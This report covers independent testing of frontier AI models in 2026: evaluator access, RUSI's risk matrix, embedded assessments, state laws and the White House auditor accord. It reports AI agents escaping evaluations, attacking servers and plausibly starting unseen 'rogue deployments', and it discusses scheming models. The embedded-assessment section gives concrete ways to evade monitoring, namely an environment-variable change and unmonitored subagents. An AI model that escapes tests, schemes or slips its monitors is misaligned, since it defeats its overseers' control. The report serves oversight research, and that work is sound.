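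Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

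The talks produced a way to discuss incidents and a broad principle about human control, but no known commitment on testing. The incident channel could still be useful to testers. If an American AI agent escaped from an evaluation and attacked a server in Shanghai, officials could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident and to help stop it. To prevent another attack, they would also need to share what the test had revealed about the model, which American and Chinese export controls could both limit.

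## Independent evaluators and the terms companies set for them

METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators outside government have no general legal right to test a closed model. They work by invitation, under contracts that determine what they may see, what they must keep secret and what they may publish. During 2026 a few companies began letting them examine unreleased internal models and work in company offices. In December six companies promised the White House that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the year.

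### From invitation to publication

METR, an American non-profit, studies whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own. Early in 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that developers use internally. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies also answered METR's detailed questionnaire about the models, how staff used them and how the companies monitored them.

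METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies had a say over the non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's summary. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that they could not veto the public report. METR also stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. This statement is useful because readers can't see the redacted material to judge its importance themselves.

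METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. Companies would not have wanted this finding published, which suggests that METR did control its conclusions. It probably helped that four companies shared the embarrassment, so a harsh report about one company would be a better test.

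Confidentiality limits what METR's own staff know as well as what the public learns. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". The system covers METR's relationships with developers as well as access to their models, so outsiders may not always know that an evaluation is happening.

METR relies on donations. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a forum post about its funding, says that METR had not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. Its fundraising page on Every.org, *METR*, says it can't accept money from employees of frontier AI companies. METR can afford to refuse money from these sources because it has other funding, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

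METR still depends on the companies for free model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that disliked a report could stop providing both without breaking any law. METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

### What five developers offer

The companies' safety policies barely commit them to outside testing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to it only "as appropriate", and OpenAI commits to working with third parties "when available and feasible". The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, also recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate".

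| Developer | Independent evaluators | Known access in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Internal models in the February–March pilot, three weeks testing its monitoring of agents, Claude Opus 5.5 before release, an assessment of Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI | METR, Redwood Research | Internal models in the pilot, GPT-5.6 Sol before release, six days investigating an incident, three weeks testing its monitoring |
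| Google DeepMind | METR | Internal models in the pilot |
| Meta | METR, Irregular | Internal models in the pilot, a cyber test by Irregular in which a model reached the internet |
| xAI | None known | METR does not list it among the companies it has worked with |

The table leaves out government testers and relies heavily on METR's records, so it may miss evaluators who publish less. xAI, for example, has an agreement with CAISI and may have private arrangements with others. But Anthropic and OpenAI clearly gave METR more varied access than Google, Meta and xAI did. METR's list of publications includes no pre-release evaluation of a model from those three companies in 2026.

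Anthropic also names its testers. Its system card for Mythos 5.2 has sections on METR's findings about the model's capabilities and on AISI's work, as Mowshowitz shows. METR published its summary of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day OpenAI's limited preview began, and its summary of Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day that model launched, so the first users could read an outside opinion immediately. In 2024 the public waited weeks for the British and American institutes' reports on Sonnet and o1.

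An evaluator's access can also depend on its country. METR tested Opus 5.5 before release in the same month that the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to make AISI wait for new models.

The version of the model that evaluators test matters as much as the date. Some independent evaluators have had versions without the usual refusals. Charnock and colleagues give METR and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, as examples. The five companies have no common format for reporting which versions they provide or how many days they allow for ordinary pre-release tests, so they are harder to compare on both points.

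Evaluators with deep access can find things that no test of a finished model would reveal. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He disagreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds. Without METR's estimate, outside critics would have had much less evidence.

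### Obstacles during a test

An evaluator with a signed contract may still struggle to do the work. A rate limit, which caps how many requests a tester can send in a given time, can stretch a two-day test to two weeks. Charnock and colleagues list high rate limits among the things an evaluator inside a company might need.

Models also change during testing. Suppose an evaluator improves the instructions for the tasks a model failed and runs those tasks again. If the developer has updated the model in between, the evaluator can't tell whether the new instructions or the new model raised the score. Even when the model stays fixed during the test, the company may soon change the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that evaluators state the conditions under which each finding holds, and withdraw it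 automatically when those conditions change.

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, met some of the worst obstacles when they investigated how OpenAI's models had come to attack Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI responded to some of these problems by supplying fuller transcripts and agreeing to two more visits, which lengthened the investigation from two days to six.

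Evaluators may also get access too late. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal. It has noted that signs of scheming may grow during training and then stop being visible, so a test of the finished model could miss them. During one phase of training of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model wrote about being tested rose from 2% to over 20%, according to research that Charnock and colleagues cite. To see such a change, an evaluator needs checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training.

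Apollo suggests starting with an arrangement in which the evaluator supplies the tests and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints while training continues. This would not delay a release or give outsiders access to a sensitive model. But the evaluator would have to trust the developer to run the tests properly, so the arrangement would work best as a first step towards direct access.

### RUSI's Access-Risk Matrix

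Developers often refuse deeper access on security grounds without specifying which kind of access creates which danger. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to make that argument more precise in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Their Access-Risk Matrix, published by RUSI in May, came out of three online workshops held between October and December 2025 with evaluators, security specialists, AI companies and governments. The paper draws on 39 experts in all, and Google supported the project. The paper covers independent evaluators of closed models and excludes government regulators and open-weight models.

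Each row of the matrix is a type of access, and there are eight:

- sending prompts and reading the answers
- reading the model's internals, such as its weights and activations
- changing those internals
- system settings, such as the standing instructions a model receives
- training data
- the developer's own test data and results
- the tools and outside systems connected to the model
- the computers that run it.

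The columns are risks, from theft of the model to accidents and stolen passwords. Where access creates a risk, the matrix rates that risk high, medium or low. A high rating means the access would be a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. It doesn't mean an attack is likely. The authors call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them as evidence from real evaluations accumulates.

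Permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest type of access overall, because someone could remove the model's safeguards or insert a backdoor. Sending prompts is among the least risky, but it still creates seven of the eight risks. The table shows how these risks apply to an evaluator who has three weeks to question an unreleased model through an interface, with some of the safeguards that Hurel and colleagues propose for each.

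| Risk | Rating | How it could happen | Matching safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Someone collects a huge number of answers and trains a copy on them | Hidden marks in the output, session logs, a duty to destroy data |
| Reconstructing capabilities | Low | A rival maps the model's abilities by probing it | An interface limited to the agreed task, review of query patterns |
| Manipulating the model | None | Prompts do not alter the model itself | None needed |
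| Jailbreak | High | Patterns in the refusals show how to get past them | A time limit on attacks, agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Someone uses a jailbreak or a dangerous answer to cause harm | Vetting, a deadline for telling the developer about dangerous abilities |
| Accidental exposure | Low | A tester reveals a weakness by mistake | Secure storage, training, a duty to report incidents |
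| Stolen credentials | Medium | An attacker takes the evaluator's password or access key | Hardware security keys, monitoring for unusual use |
| Access that outlasts the test | Medium | The account still works in the fourth week | Automatic expiry, a checklist for closing accounts |

In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in the year and later probed its public systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes nobody reached sensitive information. If the key had given access to an unreleased model with its refusals removed, the attackers could have used that model until someone noticed.

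Most of the safeguards are cheap and familiar from ordinary computer security. Developers would be responsible for the technical ones, such as expiring accounts, and would share responsibility with evaluators for nearly all the procedures and contract terms. Most of the risks in this row have a practical remedy, so the matrix makes it harder for a developer to reject every request by citing security in general.

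The high rating for jailbreaks needs interpretation, though, because companies often invite evaluators specifically to find them. The danger is that the method leaks before the developer has fixed the flaw. A strict limit on attempts would reduce that danger but could also keep evaluators from finding the jailbreaks they were invited to look for.

The matrix has no separate row for a model with reduced safeguards. An evaluator who questions the public version would fall in the same row as one who questions a version that never refuses, although a stolen password could do far more damage in the second case. The matrix also concentrates on human attackers and human mistakes, but in the July incidents at AISI, the model itself caused the trouble and nobody stole anything. A revised matrix should include a column for a model that escapes from its test.

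### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. They normally work in the developer's offices, where they can test internal systems, read documents and question staff. In a September 2026 paper published by GovAI, a research non-profit, Charnock and colleagues argue that developers should start hosting these assessments now.

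They argue that on-site evaluation can be more secure than remote access. If an evaluator works remotely, the developer has to expose an interface to the internet and trust the evaluator's network. A thief could also do more with deeper access. An on-site evaluator can use a company laptop in a locked room, under supervision, with no way to take copies home. The European Central Bank inspects banks in a similar way, with secured offices and read-only access to the bank's systems.

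This argument is convincing for model internals and monitoring systems. It is weaker for knowledge people carry in their heads, since an embedded evaluator may overhear a conversation about next year's training plans. Developers can seat evaluators away from unrelated work and bar them from joining a competitor for a period afterwards. Ordinary employees can often move straight to a rival, so an evaluator under such a restriction might even pose less risk than an employee.

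METR tried the approach at Anthropic in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. Some of the flaws were very simple. Changing one environment variable (a setting that a program reads from the computer it runs on) could make an agent's traffic appear to come from something other than Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and so escape the monitoring. A bug also left subagents, the helpers that an agent starts, unmonitored.

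METR called the first flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence for embedded work, because an evaluator who tested only the model could not have found it. The published account of the exercise doesn't cover whether METR checked what happened after the monitors raised an alarm, which matters just as much.

The investigation at OpenAI in July and August was the second embedded assessment. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found new vulnerabilities in it. All three projects were temporary. But by late September Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to a review team with "ongoing access", including desks, laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessors. Sam Altman had promised employee-like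 access at OpenAI, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had expressed only general support.

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and an evaluator need to settle before starting.

| Question | Main options | Their recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, the model's alignment | At least all three |
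| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with access equal to that of comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is done, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | By arrangement, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | On a schedule and after serious events, until continuous access is possible |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
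| What do they publish? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body |

Continuous access is their most demanding recommendation, but other industries already have it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps staff at the largest American banks. AI developers change their internal systems much faster than nuclear operators change their reactors, so the findings from a three-week visit soon go out of date. But there are few skilled evaluators, and a permanent team at one company would leave fewer people to test other companies' models.

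### Staying independent at close quarters

An evaluator who spends a year in a company's office will make friends there and may hope for a job. Regulators in other industries have standard remedies for this problem. Senior US bank examiners must wait one year before accepting pay from certain banks they have supervised, and nuclear regulators rotate their inspectors. Charnock and colleagues suggest both measures for AI. They also suggest that members of the evaluator's staff who work outside the company check the embedded team's findings.

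All three remedies have drawbacks. A new evaluator needs weeks to learn a developer's systems, so frequent rotation would lose much of the benefit of having an evaluator there. Long bans on future employment with developers would discourage applicants, because developers are the field's main employers. The outside check seems the best option for now, since it costs less and doesn't require a second expert team for every company.

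Company logs pose a problem here, as they would in the European Commission's evaluations. A developer that can read both the logs and the evaluator's notes could quietly fix a problem before it is reported, or work out which employee has been talking to the evaluator. The contract should therefore limit who inside the company may see the logs and notes, and protect evaluators' right to report wrongdoing.

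Publication terms matter even more. Amodei proposes letting companies redact material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. The commercial category is the weak point, because a finding that a company's monitoring doesn't work is both unfavourable and commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators state whether a redaction affects their conclusions, which would at least show readers which redactions to be suspicious of.

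Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings while still disclosing the visit's purpose and dates. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part in a first trial. It would be a serious mistake in a permanent arrangement, because the company would have the strongest reason to use it when the findings were worst.

### What state laws add

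State law does little to change the companies' control over access. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that uses none can comply by explaining its approach.

SB 53 covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, which most pre-release testing misses. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Companies write these summaries themselves. An embedded evaluator could supply better evidence, but the law doesn't require one.

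New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to hire an outside evaluator.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's requirements on safety frameworks. A compliance audit is narrower than a test of the model, since an auditor might confirm that a company followed its published procedure without finding out whether the procedure works. The value of the audits will depend on how much technical checking the auditors do.

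### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists xAI as a signatory instead of SpaceX; Musk runs both companies. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

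The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published dates that it had agreed with the companies. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

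*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The list of deadlines also does not specify what the auditors will examine, whether they will see unreleased models, or who will read their reports. A company could meet the first deadline by hiring a firm only to review its paperwork.

Another problem is that the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against except each company's existing policies. They could use that month to learn the company's systems and comment on the draft standards, but an auditor that helps write a standard will find it harder to criticise it later.

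The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine. Until it does, the main penalty for missing a deadline is embarrassment. That may be enough to get six auditors hired, since the public can easily check whether a company has named one. It protects much less against a shallow audit, which outsiders would struggle to recognise.

### Who could serve as an auditor

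METR's skill makes it an obvious candidate for auditor, but it may not want the job. It explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. It has done much deeper work since. But METR has avoided payment for evaluations, so it can't easily become an auditor that companies hire unless somebody else pays.

Large accounting firms are used to confidential records, professional rules and hostile questions. They could check whether a company's board received the right reports, or whether staff followed the release procedure. They would probably need help to judge whether a model was hiding its abilities or whether an agent could escape from its test environment. Some may sell other services to the AI companies they check, which would be a conflict of interest.

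A group of organisations could cover more of the work. An accounting firm might examine decisions and records, METR or Apollo Research might test the models, and a security company might check how well the weights are protected. Brundage and colleagues recommend such arrangements when no single auditor has all the skills. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other possible auditors, so they have an interest in the idea, but the work does require a range of skills.

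The auditor would need some minimum independence from its client. Charnock and colleagues list full control over the report, disclosure of conflicts, no significant commercial ties, and no payment that depends on the result. These conditions are reasonable but hard to meet when the company chooses the auditor, pays it and may hire it again.

One remedy is to stop companies from paying their own auditors directly. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with initial money from the Frontier Model Forum. No single company could then threaten an auditor's whole income. But the Forum belongs to the industry, so someone else should choose the auditors. Otherwise the companies would jointly regain the influence they had given up.

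Brundage and colleagues also propose accreditation for auditors and a body that could revoke it, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. Nobody could set this up by 31 December, but auditors could immediately state how much confidence their work supports. The paper defines four assurance levels. The lowest matches the best current practice, the second requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, and the top two aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

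Finding six suitable auditors in four weeks will be difficult, and some of the best candidates have other commitments. Those who accept may find it harder to work for the European Commission, which must consider an expert's recent contracts with developers. An evaluator with many foreign staff could lose part of its team if the US government again restricted access to a model by nationality. The companies could make the search more credible by publishing each auditor's name, fee, past dealings with the company and terms of access when they announce each appointment.
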